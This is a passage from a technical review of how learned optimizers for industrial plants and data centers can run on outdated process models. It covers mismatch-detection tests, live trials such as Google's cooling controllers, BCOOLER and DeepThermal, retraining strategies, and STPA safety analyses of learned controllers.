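There is less evidence on fine-tuning after a small change. Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to set the coolant valve of a simulated 7.08-cubic-meter chemical reactor, then fine-tuned it on one about 2.5% smaller (6.90 cubic meters). The pretrained policy did better than one trained from scratch on the smaller reactor, and they conclude that such policies can be fine-tuned safely. But they plot the rewards without stating how much performance the policy lost before fine-tuning,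 and a 2.5% change is a mild test. Unlike a catalyst's activity, a reactor's volume also would not normally keep changing while the policy adapts.

### Watching prediction errors

The most obvious test for a stale model is to compare its predictions with what happens, but how well this works depends heavily on how far ahead the model predicts. Suppose the model's gain is 2 °C per tonne of steam, the true gain is −1, and the steam increases by 0.1 tonnes in a minute. A one-minute prediction from the latest reading will be wrong by 0.3 °C, which is easy to mistake for noise. If the steam increases by 1.5 tonnes over fifteen minutes and the model gets no new readings in that time, the error will be 4.5 °C.

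Jiang and colleagues found this effect at Suncor. They scored each model both on predictions one minute ahead and as a pure simulation, in which it received the inputs but never the measured outputs. A score of 100% is perfect, and a negative score is worse than always predicting the average. On the 2005 plant tests, the kerosene unit's models averaged 87.4% for one-minute predictions but 33.64% as simulations. On five weeks of data from 2007, the one-minute scores were still very good and some had improved, but most simulation scores had fallen sharply and at least one was negative. A monitor based on one-minute errors would not have flagged a model that apparently had two gains of the wrong sign.

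Simulation scores have the opposite fault, because disturbances lower them even when the model is right. One variable on the naphtha unit also had a negative simulation score. Yet its predictions up to 15 minutes ahead were the best of the unit's eight variables, and its responses were close to the originals when Jiang and colleagues re-estimated them from new data, so they classed the negative score as a false alarm. As a compromise, they average the prediction scores over every horizon that the controller uses, then average the result with the simulation score. A bad model typically loses accuracy quickly as the horizon lengthens.

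Control performance is an even poorer guide. On the kerosene unit, the immediate cause of the broken limits was a tank's level-control valve, which had developed backlash (play in its mechanism) over two years. The predictive controller kept moving other variables to bring the valve back into range. Retraining a model in response to such symptoms would leave the worn valve in place and might build its backlash into the model.

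A policy does not predict readings, so engineers would have to maintain a separate model of the plant and monitor its prediction error. A large error would show that the plant had changed, but not whether the policy's setpoints were now unsafe.

### Finding which gain is wrong

A predictive controller may have dozens of inputs and outputs, and testing every gain in the plant is expensive. Engineers have therefore developed mismatch tests, which search ordinary operating data for model gains that no longer fit the plant. Kano and colleagues summarize a survey of 305 predictive control applications in Japan, in which responding to performance deterioration made up 33% of the maintenance problems that engineers named.

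These tests start from the residual, which is the measured output minus the model's output without offset correction. If the true gain *K* differs from the model's gain *M*, the residual contains (*K* − *M*)*u*, so it should vary with the input *u*. But a controller moves its inputs together. If steam and reflux always rise at the same time, an error in the steam gain will make the residual follow the reflux too.

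Badwe, Shah and colleagues (2008), in *Model-Plant Mismatch Detection in MPC Applications using Partial Correlation Analysis*, choose a period with many setpoint changes and estimate the part of each input's movement that those changes caused, which removes the controller's reactions to disturbances. They then subtract whatever the other inputs can predict, both from that part and from the residual, and correlate what remains of the two.

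In a simulation with three inputs and three outputs, the model underestimated two of the first input's gains by 50%. The partial correlation test gave values of 0.38 and 0.40 for the two faulty gains and at most 0.08 in magnitude for the seven correct ones. Ordinary correlation was misleading because its largest values, −0.88 and −0.87, were for the third input, whose gains were all correct. In a second simulation, every gain had some error, and the test still identified the one that was far worse than the rest. Olivier and Craig also used partial correlation to locate mismatch in a simulated ore mill.

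Kano and colleagues use a different calculation. For each output, they try to explain the residual with the values of every input over the previous 40 sampling intervals, and keep only the values that pass a statistical test. They then repeat this selection while adding more and more artificial noise to the residual. An input that is still selected under heavy noise gets a high score. In the distillation simulation, the two gains with large errors (50% and 20%) scored 5.15 and 0.93, and no other gain scored above 0.03.

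The method gave less clear results on a simulated reactor where one gain, from coolant flow to reactor temperature, was 20% too high. That gain had the highest score, 23.2. But coolant temperature, which happened to have a correlation of 0.97 with coolant flow, scored 11.6 for its effect on reactor temperature and 14.0 for its effect on liquid volume, which it doesn't influence in the model. When two inputs are this closely correlated, no calculation on the same data can reliably separate their effects.

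Partial correlation also pointed to the two reversed gains on Suncor's kerosene unit, from the reboiler's outlet temperature to a pressure valve and from reflux flow to the tank's level valve. Badwe and colleagues describe this as exact agreement with an independent analysis, but they say that both analyses used the same data, which makes the confirmation weaker. Jiang and colleagues took their estimates from a week when the controller was off and operators moved the setpoints by hand to keep the unit in its safe range. Those operators were reacting to the readings, and such feedback can give an estimated gain the wrong sign. The level valve also had backlash, so wear may explain part of the change. Something on the unit had clearly changed, but a few planned setpoint steps would have given better evidence of whether the signs had reversed.

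The need for setpoint changes is the main practical limit on these tests. Badwe and colleagues show that without them, the residual is related to the inputs only through the inverse of the controller, so nobody can determine the size of the mismatch. They expect a higher optimization layer to move the setpoints regularly. *Model life extension for continuous process* (2023), which corrects aging models from routine data, assumes only that at least one setpoint changes every several months and that the plant ages far more slowly than the setpoints change. Frequent changes don't help much if they are responses to disturbances, as they may be when an optimizer recalculates its targets from each new set of readings.

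The tests can also miss serious errors. *Detection of Significant Model-Plant Mismatch Using Stepwise Method for Model-Based Control*, a conference abstract, reports that a significant partial correlation indicates serious mismatch, but that mismatch may be serious even when the partial correlation is small. Conversely, Tufa and Ka (2016) say in *Effect of Model Plant Mismatch on MPC Performance and Mismatch Threshold Determination* that a statistically significant mismatch may have no effect on control. Engineers could set a threshold using the gain ratio, raising an alarm only when *K*/*M* falls outside 0.5 to 1.5. Within that range, each full move at least halves the error in a static process. An economic optimizer would need a narrower range.

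All of this evidence comes from individual cases. Jiang, Badwe and Kano and their colleagues don't report how many false alarms a plant should expect in a year, or how long a real change would go unnoticed. Their calculations also assume linear responses, but a neural network's gain varies with operating conditions. A test that pools data from high and low flow could therefore average errors of +1 and −1 to zero.

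### Why density and disagreement can stay quiet

Machine learning offers two other kinds of test, which don't need to wait for the plant's response. A data-density test checks how common the present readings were in the training records. One version compares the distribution of recent readings with the distribution in training by means of the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For readings sorted into bins, it is

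√( 1 − Σ√(*pq*) ),

where *p* and *q* are the shares of training data and recent data in each bin. If the exchanger ran at full flow for 90% of the training records and at two-thirds flow for 10%, and those shares are now reversed, the distance is √(1 − 0.6), or about 0.63. The test would flag the change at once, whether or not the model is accurate at low flow.

An ensemble test compares the predictions of several networks that engineers have trained on the same records, with different starting weights or different samples of the data. The predictions tend to agree where records are plentiful and spread apart where there are too few records to constrain them, so a wide spread is a sign that the networks have little data for those conditions. The uncertainty estimate described in the previous section, which kept a simulated polymer reactor near its recorded conditions, serves a similar purpose.

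Both tests use only the inputs. Suppose five networks estimate the exchanger's gain at 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 °C per tonne, a standard deviation of about 0.07. Then a change of feed that no instrument registers cuts the true gain to 0.8. The networks have the same weights and receive the same readings as before, so they give the same five estimates. All five are now wrong, but their standard deviation is still about 0.07. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) makes the general point that tests that monitor only the input data can't detect a changed response when the inputs haven't changed.

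When a controlled plant changes, the model's inputs usually shift somewhat, but the new values may resemble ones in the training data. Suppose a fouled exchanger needs 12 tonnes of steam instead of 10 to hold 140 °C. The training records include many hours at 12 tonnes and 140 °C, all from days when the feed was cold. If feed temperature isn't an input, a fouled exchanger on a mild day is indistinguishable from a clean one on a cold day. If it is an input, a density test that considers the readings jointly can detect the unusual combination, but separate range checks would pass all three values.

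Density tests also raise alarms about changes that don't matter. According to *Request-and-Reverify* (2018), false positives are the major drawback of detectors that don't use the true outcome, because noise is hard to tell from a real change in the distribution. In many machine learning applications, outcomes are expensive because a person has to label them. An exchanger's outlet temperature is available a few minutes later at no extra cost, so there is little reason to rely on the inputs alone. There is more reason to do so for product quality if it depends on a daily laboratory sample.

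The next table applies the four tests to three events in the exchanger.

| Event | Prediction error | Mismatch test | Ensemble disagreement | Data density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow falls to a rarely recorded rate, where the model happens to be right | Quiet | Quiet | Probably an alarm | Alarm |
| An unmeasured feed change cuts the gain from 2 to 0.8, with the outlet unchanged and the steam steady | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet |
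| The same feed change, followed by a planned two-tonne rise in steam within the usual range | An error of 2.4 °C | Points to steam after enough such moves | Quiet | Quiet |

### Moving the plant to find out

In the second of those events, no analysis of the readings can help, because they contain no information about the gain. Somebody has to move the steam. The size and number of moves needed are easy to estimate for a simple case. Suppose that disturbances scatter each settled outlet reading independently, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The measured effect of a step of *s* tonnes then has a standard deviation of √2 °C, and telling a true gain *K* from the believed gain *M* by three standard errors takes about

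18 / ( *s*²(*M* − *K*)² )

steps. With one-tonne steps and a believed gain of 2, that is 13 steps for a true gain of 0.8, but only two for a true gain of 5 or −1. The changes that would make the control loop unstable are the quickest to find. Halving the steps to half a tonne, perhaps because the outlet is close to its limit, raises the 13 steps to 50.

An analyst can add this to a loss scenario by recording which plant change would alter the gain, whether any input would show the change, and how long the planned steps would take to detect it. At one step a day, confirming the drop to 0.8 would take nearly two weeks. Until then, the optimizer's permitted moves have to be safe for either gain.

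## Live trials and deployed optimizers

Most learned controllers are tested only in simulation. In *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026) reviewed 28 studies of data center control and found that 18 tested their controllers only in simulation, while five tested them on physical hardware or in a working facility. They classified the studies from their abstracts, which can mislead. In the abstract of *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, for example, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe case studies on "a real-world data center cooling system" with energy savings of up to 4.09%, but the savings come from a simulation that they calibrated with the facility's records. They also trained their controllers in that simulation, so each controller ran on exactly the plant it had learned, and its process model could not be wrong.

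### Three hours of exploration against a week of history

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the best documented trials on real equipment. The controller regulated the temperature and pressure of the air on one of Google's server floors. The floor had dozens of air handling units, each with a fan that blows hot air past a coil of chilled water. The controller set the fan speeds and water valves itself, replacing the PID loops instead of supervising them.

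Its process model is a linear formula, which makes it unusually easy to read:

*x*[*t*] = Σ *A*ₖ*x*[*t* − *k*] + Σ *B*ₖ*u*[*t* − *k*] + *Cd*[*t* − 1].

Here *x* stands for the temperatures and pressures, *u* for the fan and valve commands, and *d* for conditions the controller cannot influence, such as server load and the temperature of the incoming water. The sums cover the last five 30-second time steps. The model of how the plant responds to commands is in *B*ₖ, which gives the direct effect of each command, and *A*ₖ, which determines how long the effect lasts. The controller used this formula for model predictive control and made a new plan every 30 seconds.

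Lazic and colleagues had plenty of historical plant data but considered it too uniform to learn from. They began with a model that predicted no change, then spent three hours making small, random adjustments to every fan and valve, within a range that past operation suggested was safe.

They compared the resulting model with two others of the same form. One learned from a week of records from the PID loops, 56 times as much data as the first model had. The other learned from three hours in which the controller always made the move that its latest model predicted to be best, with no deliberate exploration. Each model then controlled the floor for about a day. In the table, "on target" means within 0.25 °C of the desired temperature and within a narrow pressure band. The costs combine fan power and water use.

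| Training data | Average cost when on target | Share of data on target | Average cost, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hours of random moves | 110.2 | 85.8% | 115.9 |
| A week of PID records | 117.9 | 77.2% | 116.6 |
| Three hours of best-guess moves | 140.4 | 87.9% | 139.9 |

The model trained on PID records cost 7% more than the exploration model when on target. Over all the data the two cost almost the same, but the model trained on PID records held its targets less often. Because water temperature and server load differed between the test days, Lazic and colleagues also compared costs within four combinations of temperature and load. Each model was tested for only a day, but the exploration model was cheapest in all four combinations. The model trained on PID records cost 3% to 12% more, and the one trained on best-guess moves cost 18% to 31% more.

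Their explanation for why the PID records were weak training data also applies to the fixed-setpoint heat exchanger. The PID loops kept the temperature of the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees above that of the incoming water. A model trained on those records may learn this offset, which the old controller created, and miss the effect of the fans and valves. The best-guess data covered a wider range of commands than the PID records, but the model trained on it did worst. A wide range is apparently not enough when every command is a reaction to the readings, though this model also had far less data than the one trained on PID records.

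The exploration model also did better than the PID loops it replaced, cutting the dollar cost by 6% when given the same targets. When it controlled the temperature at the servers directly, which the loops could not do, it saved about 9%. The loops were still cheaper when the water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded.

During operation, the controller updated its model only from examples whose prediction error was more than twice the usual size, so that hours of uneventful data would not outweigh the informative examples. This rule suits sudden changes better than gradual ones. A gain that drifts slowly may never produce a large error in a 30-second prediction, so the controller could ignore the data that would correct its model. Lazic and colleagues accept in a footnote that a long-running system may need to explore again to deal with drift, but they do not consider the problem further.

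### A guarantee that depends on the process model

Google also used AI to run the cooling plants that supply its data centers with chilled water. The trade publication Cooling Post reported average energy savings of around 30% after a few months of use. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane adapted the method to ordinary buildings. Their optimizer, BCOOLER, controlled the setpoints for chillers, cooling towers and pumps, and how many of each ran. They tested it at a university and at a commercial building with shops, apartments and a clinic.

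BCOOLER's network takes 50 measurements and 12 candidate settings as inputs and makes 25 predictions about the next 15 minutes, without predicting how readings change from moment to moment. One prediction is the plant's average power use. Each of the other 24 is the highest or lowest value that a reading with a limit, such as a maximum water temperature, will reach. Predicting these extremes accounts for brief peaks that an average would obscure.

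Every five minutes, BCOOLER generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed a list of 59 rules about the settings themselves. It then discarded any combination that it expected to break one of the 24 limits. For an upper limit *L*, a combination survived only if

*μ* + *σ* ≤ *L*,

where *μ* is the average prediction of ten networks with different starting weights and *σ* is the standard deviation of their predictions. From the survivors it usually picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement between the networks. About one decision in twenty was exploratory and favored options that looked promising but uncertain. Luo and colleagues retrained the networks every day on the data collected so far.

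In live trials, BCOOLER alternated daily with the existing rule-based controller for three months at each of two sites. The comparison included only hours with similar weather and cooling load, and excluded the two hours after each handover. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned the existing controllers beforehand, so they were a better baseline than many buildings have.

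Luo and colleagues write that this procedure keeps the plant within its limits if the prediction model is correct, which follows directly from the filter. But in STPA, a wrong prediction model is one of the main reasons a controller gives an unsafe command, so the guarantee holds only when the cause the analyst is looking for is absent. Later in the paper, they describe how early versions of the model were badly wrong.

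Varying the settings in the model's inputs often did not change its predictions at all. The old controller followed fixed rules and had left many settings constant throughout the records, so a network could predict those records with low error from the measurements alone. Such a model disables the filter, because every candidate gets the same predicted peak and the filter either keeps all 100,000 or rejects them all. If the model predicts 148 °C for the heat exchanger whatever the steam flow, and the limit is 150 °C, the filter would approve ten extra tonnes of steam as well as one.

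Luo and colleagues found the fault by testing the model's responses directly. With help from cooling engineers, they listed a few dozen relationships that a correct model should reproduce. For example, two chillers use more energy than one when the cooling load is around 200 tons (about 700 kilowatts), but less when it is 800 tons. In each test, they changed one setting, kept everything else fixed and compared the predicted change with the expected one. The average score on these tests became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

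To improve the score, the BCOOLER team cut the measurements from 176 to 50 and gave different predictions different sets of inputs. In some cases they accepted a larger ordinary prediction error to get better responses. The model still did not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use, so the team trained it only on BCOOLER's own data, although the old controller had produced roughly ten times as much. They could not say how much each change helped, because testing the changes separately on a live building would have taken too long.

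These response tests are the most useful part of the work for an STPA analyst, who could write similar ones for any optimizer that predicts outcomes. However, the expected answers came from engineers' knowledge and past records, so they can become outdated as the plant changes. If fouling changes the load at which running a second chiller becomes worthwhile, an outdated model may still pass because the test's expected answer is outdated too.

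A correct model would not have been enough for safety either. The model's predictions covered only 15 minutes, but a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. To turn one off safely, the optimizer would have needed a prediction that the others could carry the load for two hours. Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules for this decision. The list of limits was also imperfect, because building managers had never had to write their limits in a form software could use. Some combinations of limits left no permitted action, and some limits were so tight that both BCOOLER and the old controller broke them. Overall, BCOOLER stayed within its limits about as often as the old controller.

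The building's own control system could modify an unsafe setting, and it returned control to the old rules if BCOOLER broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action. Staff at either company could also switch BCOOLER off. Only a person could switch it back on, which gave someone a chance to find out what had gone wrong before it restarted.

### Recalibration as a plant change

Luo and colleagues are more open than most about changes to the plant. They report that chillers lose capacity over months or years as scale, dirt and corrosion build up, then recover at once after cleaning. Temperature sensors drift and jump back when someone recalibrates them. During the live experiments, engineers also made several revisions to the software that turned BCOOLER's settings into equipment commands.

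One of BCOOLER's successes shows how such a change could become a loss scenario. The water supplied to the building had a temperature limit of 45 °F, measured by a sensor in the main pipe. The sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher, so BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F. This produced 45 °F at the main sensor and saved energy without breaking the limit.

Suppose a technician then recalibrates the chiller's sensor so that the two agree. A setpoint of 47 °F now delivers water at 47 °F, two degrees over the limit. Both sensors are now accurate, but the optimizer's response belief still includes the old offset. BCOOLER may detect the change within minutes if it compares the two readings, but it will need new data and retraining if it has learned the offset as a constant. An analyst could treat recalibration as a change that requires approval, with a lower setpoint limit until someone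 has checked the optimizer's predictions.

The trial could not show how often such things happened. Alternating days is a fair way to measure savings, because a fouled chiller handicaps both controllers equally. For the same reason, the measured saving may hardly change when the plant does, even if BCOOLER's predictions get worse. The saving will reveal an outdated model only if the change in the plant handicaps BCOOLER more than it handicaps the old rules. Luo and colleagues don't report prediction errors before and after each cleaning, recalibration or software revision.

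### Filtering a boiler's history

Random exploration is much harder to justify in a coal-fired boiler than in an office building. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained an optimizer entirely on operating records, then installed it at four power stations in China. It recommends settings for the coal mills, air valves and other equipment, and operators decide whether to apply them.

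DeepThermal uses two learned models. The first is a recurrent network that simulates the boiler, with separate blocks for grinding the coal, burning it and circulating the steam. The second is a policy that Zhan and colleagues trained on real records and the simulator's output. Only the policy produces recommendations in service. An analyst can query the simulator for the effect of opening an air valve, but the policy may not have learned everything the simulator contains.

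The training data covered one or two years of readings from more than 800 sensors, condensed into 100 to 170 measurements and 30 to 50 actions. Zhan and colleagues left out very old records because the equipment had since changed or deteriorated. Teams rarely state, as this one did, that plant changes affected their choice of training data. The records it kept presumably contain some changes too.

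The simulator learned from limited data, so a policy trained in it could come to rely on its mistakes. Zhan and colleagues used two filters to reduce this risk. One, the sensitivity filter, adds small random noise to a simulated state and action several times and measures how much the simulator's predictions vary. The training program discards the simulated step if the predictions vary more than a threshold set from the real records, such as the level that 70% of recorded steps fall below.

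Applied to the heat exchanger, this filter shows what it can and can't catch. Suppose the simulator predicts an outlet temperature of *Mu* + *b*, where *u* is the steam flow and *M* the believed gain. Noise in *u* with standard deviation *s* gives the prediction a variance of

*M*²*s*².

A model that predicts steam has no effect has a variance of zero, so it passes the filter. Gains of 2 and −2 give the same variance, so the filter treats them alike. It can remove erratic or exaggerated predictions, but not smooth ones that are wrong.

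The density filter estimates how common each simulated state and action is in the real records, using a network that learns to compress and reconstruct them. If the estimated density, *p*, is below a threshold, *l*, the training program keeps the step but reduces its reward, *r*, to

*r* / (1 + *κ*(*l* − *p*)).

With *κ* = 5, the value Zhan and colleagues used on standard test problems, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward. The policy can still learn from unusual conditions, but their apparent benefit must be larger for training to favor them. Zhan and colleagues describe both filters only as part of training, so a change in the boiler after training would not trigger either one.

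The optimizer takes the chemical properties of the coal as an input, which operators can enter by hand when no sensor provides them. In that case, if the coal changes and nobody enters the new analysis, the optimizer recommends settings for the previous coal because its information about the plant's state is out of date.

The display could make this harder to notice. It shows each current setting beside the recommended one and uses red when they are far apart. Suppose an experienced operator has correctly adjusted the air for the new coal. The stale recommendation then differs more from the operator's setting, so the display shows more red and prompts the operator to undo the adjustment. In STPA terms, the optimizer's output is feedback that can corrupt the operator's own process model.

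Zhan and colleagues say the tests lasted 1 to 1.5 hours, although one in their appendix took just over two. In six tests at two stations, the maximum gains in combustion efficiency ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points. The largest gain, from 93.34% to 93.99%, took about an hour. The tests compared efficiency before and after optimization with no parallel control, so other changes during a test could have contributed to the gains.

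A maximum also overstates the typical benefit. If 60 independent readings scatter around an unchanged average with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the highest will be about 0.23 points above that average. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the results, since other signs of better combustion usually improved too. In one test, unburned carbon in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%. But an hour is far too short for the boiler to age.

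A later project led by the same researcher ran for much longer. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data center. They saved 14% to 21% of cooling energy and broke no safety or operating limits. On the project's website, Zhan and colleagues list changing server loads and servers being moved among the main difficulties, so a process model could easily become outdated there.

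Zero violations in 2,000 hours is encouraging, but the risk could still be fairly high. If violations occur independently at a constant rate of one every 670 hours, or about four weeks, there is a 5% chance of seeing none in 2,000 hours. The rate could also vary, from close to zero while the room resembles the training data to much higher after a change.

### Training on plant states that never occurred

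*When the Plant Thinks Ahead*, a November 2026 article by the chemical company Evonik, describes COMPAS, a system in use at the company's Oxeno sites in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. According to the article, historical data covers only a fraction of the possible plant states, and some states have never occurred. Engineers therefore built a physical simulation of the process and validated it against real operating data. They then simulated more than one million operating scenarios and trained networks to reproduce the results.

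COMPAS is a fast network that imitates a physics simulator. It uses current process data to recommend an efficient operating point within seconds, and operators make the final decision. One application is the production of 1-butene, which takes a lot of energy to separate from similar molecules. By Evonik's own figures, early applications used about 6% less steam per unit of product and cut carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8%. The company expects savings of 9% to 18% in the long run.

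A simulation avoids the main faults of closed-loop records. Engineers can vary the steam while holding the feed constant, so the network can learn the effect of steam alone. They can also include feed compositions that the plant has not yet received. If composition is one of the network's inputs, the network may still predict the plant's response correctly when a new feed arrives.

However, the million scenarios add much less to validation, because engineers can compare the simulation with the plant only in states that the plant has been in. Beyond those states, the network's accuracy depends on the simulation's equations and values. Some values, such as the boiling points of pure substances, do not change. An analyst should check the values that can change with wear or fouling, such as how well a column separates its feed.

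The savings also come partly from running with less margin. Evonik says that operators traditionally run such plants with extra margin to protect product quality, and that COMPAS finds the best balance between quality and energy use. Here, a wrong prediction would mainly risk product that fails its specification. If an optimizer moved a plant closer to a temperature or pressure limit in the same way, a small error in its process model that the old margin had covered could become dangerous.

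Other recent announcements suggest that companies are moving toward less human involvement. *Trane Technologies and AWS collaborate to accelerate energy efficiency and building decarbonization* (Amazon, 2025) reports that BrainBox AI autonomously controls heating and cooling at three Amazon grocery fulfillment centers. The companies report nearly 15% lower energy use and plan to extend the system to more than 30 sites. Trane, the partner in the BCOOLER trials, has since bought the system's developer. In the process industries, *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026) reports that Honeywell announced a product for autonomous control room operations at Borouge International. A November 2026 release on PR Newswire describes work by the Chinese automation company SUPCON and Jingbo Petrochemical toward a plant that runs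 autonomously with a large time-series model.

If such systems write their own setpoints, operators can no longer ignore a recommendation they doubt, as they can with both DeepThermal and COMPAS. That check works at least while operators still have enough practice to tell when a recommendation is wrong.

### How much old data to keep

Retraining is the usual remedy for an outdated model, but installations differ widely in how often they do it. BCOOLER's engineers retrained it every day, while DeepThermal's design allows for retraining every few months. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for continual learning in deployed reinforcement learning, describes a more common practice of stopping training once the system goes into service.

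Even daily retraining can leave a model out of date if it keeps all the old records. Suppose an optimizer has 90 days of data from a heat exchanger with a gain of 2 °C per tonne, and then fouling or a feed change cuts the gain to 0.8. Each day contributes the same number and size of steam changes, and no input distinguishes the old records from the new. After a week of daily retraining, a simple model will estimate the gain at

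(90 × 2 + 7 × 0.8) / 97 = 1.91.

After another 83 days, when half the records are new, the estimate will still be 1.4. Training only on the latest 30 days would bring it to 1.72 after a week and to the correct value after a month. But a 30-day window in October contains no summer weather, so the model would no longer capture how the plant behaves in July.

DeepThermal's one to two years of records are a compromise between these risks. Where maintenance records allow it, a better approach would be to keep the old data and add an input that marks the change, such as days since the last cleaning. The network could then learn which effects of the weather stayed the same and which responses had changed.

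Retraining on a fixed schedule can also be too slow after a sudden change and wasteful when nothing has changed. In *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption*, de Menezes Rebello and colleagues (2026) propose a retraining trigger for a cyclic gas separation process. They record the value of a chosen performance indicator once the plant has settled. After each cycle, they add any unfavorable relative deviation from that value to a running total. Retraining begins when the total reaches a threshold, before the indicator breaks its limit.

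Suppose the indicator worsens by 0.1% of its reference value every cycle and the threshold is 5%. After *n* cycles, the deviations add up to 0.1% × *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which passes 5% on the tenth cycle, when the indicator itself has moved by only 1%. A simple alarm at 5% would miss this slow change for another 40 cycles.

The method then generates new data near the current operating point, fine-tunes the network and finds a new optimum. The updated model may be accurate only where the plant has been running, so the method can collect a second batch of data around the new optimum before making the final choice. The trigger depends on a visible loss of performance, so if a feed change alters the gain but not the indicator, the running total stays at zero and the old model remains in use.

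### What short trials can show about staleness

The live trials give good evidence that learned optimizers can save energy on real equipment, but much weaker evidence about how long a process model stays accurate, partly because the trials are short. If a plant changes in an important way once a year on average, at random times, a trial of length *t* years has a 1 − e^(−*t*) chance of including at least one such change. That is about 22% for a three-month trial and roughly one in 6,000 for a 90-minute test.

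Site selection makes the evidence even more favorable. Before the BCOOLER trials, engineers tuned the existing controls and spent a lot of time finding faulty sensors and inconsistent units. This was sensible, but a plant with neglected instruments would be a harder test. Experts also supervised the trials. Luo and colleagues regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with the old controller's, and they discovered some data faults only by monitoring BCOOLER's performance closely or by noticing that control of the plant had reverted to the old rules. A customer who installs a finished product at thirty sites may not watch any of them as carefully.

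Companies also have little incentive to publish failures. They can switch off an optimizer that performs poorly after an equipment change without publishing anything about it. Ullah and colleagues do cite one field report of learned control degrading as conditions changed. But with few published failures and no count of withdrawn systems, nobody can calculate a failure rate from these reports.

Operators could collect better evidence without a longer trial. BCOOLER predicted the extremes of 24 readings every five minutes, and its plants underwent several changes while it was running. Operators could log those predictions alongside the dates of cleaning, recalibration and software revisions to see whether accuracy fell after each change and how many days of retraining it took to recover. BCOOLER's exploratory decisions, about 14 in a full day of control, would help engineers detect changed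 gains that don't show up in routine operation. Because each decision could alter several settings at once, engineers would still need to make a few planned changes to one setting at a time.

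## What STPA studies of learned controllers have done and found

Analysts have applied STPA to drones, aircraft, insulin pumps and office software that contain trained models. Most of these studies either leave out the process model or analyze one held by a person. None of them examines a learned supervisory optimizer in a process plant. Such an analysis may exist in a process-safety journal or a company's files, but most studies that combine STPA with machine learning are about vehicles and robots.

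*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* includes a survey of papers that combine STPA with machine learning, robotics or autonomous systems. Qi, Dong and colleagues found 144 papers and kept 31, none of which concerns a process plant. Eleven concern self-driving vehicles, five concern autonomous ships, and the rest cover systems such as drones, mobile robots, an automatic crane and a smart television. Seventeen of the 31 modify STPA or combine it with another method, which may be because plain STPA was not enough or because a new variant is easier to publish.

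Of the 31 papers, 29 model only the system's operation, and two also model how engineers develop it. For a learned optimizer, modeling only operation would leave out the stage at which it acquires most of its beliefs about how the plant responds.

### Testing a policy by experiment

Senczyszyn and colleagues go furthest in dropping the process model. Their method, RL-STPA, replaces the usual control structure with a timeline of the mission, because they hold that an analyst can't separate a policy into control elements. The analyst divides the mission into phases, using expert knowledge and groups of situations in which the network's activity looks similar, and builds a separate test for each phase. Engineers still train the policy on the whole mission so it can learn strategies that span several phases.

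The analyst then runs the policy in simulation under a grid of disturbances, such as sensor noise, actuators that lag by up to five time steps, and winds of up to 40 miles per hour. The analyst uses the conditions that tend to accompany unsafe behavior to set operating limits or to change the reward or training. After retraining, the analyst repeats the tests.

Senczyszyn and colleagues demonstrated RL-STPA on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest and must stay at least 0.25 meters from obstacles. They trained its policy for 20 million time steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. The mission had three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They report results only for obstacle avoidance, in which the drone had to get past a tree to reach a point on the other side.

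| Wind speed (meters per second) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

In still air, the success rate fell to 90% when they replaced the single tree with a cluster of three.

They conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 meters per second, provided that obstacles don't vary in size. That conclusion is too strong. The percentages are consistent with 20 flights at each wind speed, so 95% would mean one failure in 20. A policy that fails on one flight in five on average would fail at most once in 20 flights about 7% of the time.

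The study's own definition of a hazard is a bigger problem for this conclusion. The first hazard on its list is the drone violating its minimum separation from obstacles, and the drone did this in still air, during flights that counted as successes. In STPA, this is a hazard even if no collision follows.

The study also gives little explanation of why the policy failed. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the policy not avoiding the obstacle strongly enough. That is an unsafe control action, and a loss scenario should explain why it happened. The drone had a laser range sensor, GPS and motion sensors but no wind gauge, so the policy's state belief about the wind may have been wrong. The policy may also have learned in still air how far a given command would move the drone, which would make its response belief wrong in wind. The close passes in still air might not involve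 a false belief if the reward gave the policy too little incentive to keep its distance.

Senczyszyn and colleagues responded by adding 3 million training steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close. They don't report how the retrained policy performed, so the study doesn't show whether feeding hazards back into training works.

Finding loss scenarios by experiment works on any policy, however opaque, and gives failure rates under stated conditions, which a control diagram does not show. It can also produce a limit that is easy to enforce, such as a maximum wind speed of 4.5 meters per second, which anyone with a wind gauge can check.

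The main practical difficulty is the number of tests. RL-STPA lists eight kinds of disturbance, and testing every combination at five levels each would take 390,625 settings, or about 7.8 million flights at 20 per setting. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose concentrating on the most important regions, but they report no results for wind and several trees together, only for wind with one tree and for several trees without wind.

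A timeline of phases also leaves out the other controllers, such as the person who decides whether to launch the drone. The wind limit is useless if that person sees a forecast from an airport 30 kilometers away. An analyst who drew a control structure would have had to ask what feedback the launch decision depends on.

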